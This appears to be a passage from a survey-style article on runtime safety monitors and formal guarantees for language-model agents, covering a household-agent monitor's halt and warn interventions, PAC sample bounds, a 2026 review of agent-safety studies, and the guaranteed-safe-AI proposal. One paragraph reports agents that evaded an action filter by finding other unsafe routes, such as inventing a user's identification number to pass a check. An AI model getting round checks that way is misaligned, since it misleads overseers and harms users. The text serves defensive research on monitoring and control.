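Wang and colleagues tested two interventions on a household agent running on the language model GPT-4o-mini. The first halts the agent, and the second adds a warning to its instructions and lets it reason again.

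| Intervention | Threshold $\theta$ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agent still completed 80.4% as many tasks as before. Halting at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed about a sixth as many tasks as before. At least 87% of the runs with halting ended in neither an accident nor success, so much of the reduction in unsafe behaviour comes from the agent doing nothing.

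They also tested the monitor on Apollo, driving software that doesn't use a language model. With $\theta = 0.3$ it raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, although in one scenario the warning came only a hundredth of a second before. With $\theta = 0.7$ the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, and with $\theta = 0.5$ it did so in 75% of them. The longer warnings are therefore of little practical use.

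The paper's PAC analysis gives the number of recorded runs needed to estimate the probability of staying safe to within $\varepsilon$, with a chance of error of at most $\delta$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The driving tasks need 185 to 1,016, but only without smoothing, so there the program again treats unseen transitions as impossible. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per task or scenario to test whether the monitor helps with realistic amounts of data. It did on these tasks, but the PAC guarantee doesn't apply to the models they tested.

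Even with enough runs, the analysis covers only sampling error. It assumes that the abstract state contains everything relevant to the agent's next move. If the robot is more likely to forget the stove after a phone call, and no property records the call, more data will not correct the estimate. Interventions may also change the agent's behaviour, and the program doesn't update the chain while the agent runs.

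### How rare such guarantees are for language-model agents

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of LLM agents. Thirteen rely on temporal logic and only one, ProbGuard, on a probabilistic model, although language models' outputs are partly random. The review lists probabilistic specifications among ten open problems. A later check found ten eligible studies that the review had missed. One of these, AgentGuard, learns an MDP of the agent's behaviour as the agent runs and checks that model against numerical requirements.

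Most monitors in the review check one action at a time, which can leave an agent without a safe way to finish its task. In one study of agents that handle customer transactions, a filter blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They often found another unsafe route, for example by inventing a user's identification number to get past a check. A shield based on a winning region avoids part of this problem by permitting an action only if the agent can still complete the task afterwards, but it needs a model of the whole task.

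Replacing a forbidden action works better than blocking it. Agent-C, another system in the review, makes the language model generate a permitted action instead. With GPT-5, the share of runs that obeyed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the agent's score for useful work rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

Specifications are often wrong. In a benchmark where language models translate task descriptions into a formal planning language, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were grammatically valid, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. A proof about a mistranslated task may be correct and still guarantee nothing about the task the user had in mind.

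### A safety bound for advanced AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a much more ambitious use of these methods. Developers would deploy an advanced AI system only with a quantitative safety guarantee. This requires a *world model* that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

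The risky door example shows why the guarantee has to be a number. A realistic world model gives almost every action some small chance of causing harm, so requiring zero probability of harm would rule out nearly every useful system.

The main objection is that a guarantee "relative to the world model" holds only if the model is right. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of a disaster is at most one in a million under the model, but there is a 5% chance that the model leaves out something important. The proof then supports an overall bound of only about 5%, and a stricter proof would hardly improve it. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about the physical world can cover at best rough approximations of it over short periods. The safety specification is another difficulty, because nobody knows how to define harm to people precisely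 enough for a proof.

Supporters of the approach can reply that a world model need not be exact if it is cautious. A robust MDP, for example, covers a range of possible probabilities. Developers can also begin with narrow tasks, such as controlling a power grid, and have a monitor hand control over to a simpler backup system when events contradict the model. These measures reduce the chance that an error in the model leads to harm, but the size of the remaining chance is still a matter of judgement.

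In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop the necessary tools. Dantas and colleagues found in 2026 that no system yet gives formal safety guarantees for the complete tasks of language-model agents, and that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. ProbGuard has all three parts on a small scale. Its world model is a learned chain, its specification is a list of unsafe states, and its verifier is PRISM, but its experiments do not produce a certified bound.

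Writing proofs is now less of an obstacle than building world models. DafnyPro, one of the systems in the review, produced correct proofs for 86% of the programs in a standard benchmark. In another study, GPT-5 translated plans into formal models and judged very accurately whether the plans met their requirements, but nobody checked whether those formal models were correct.
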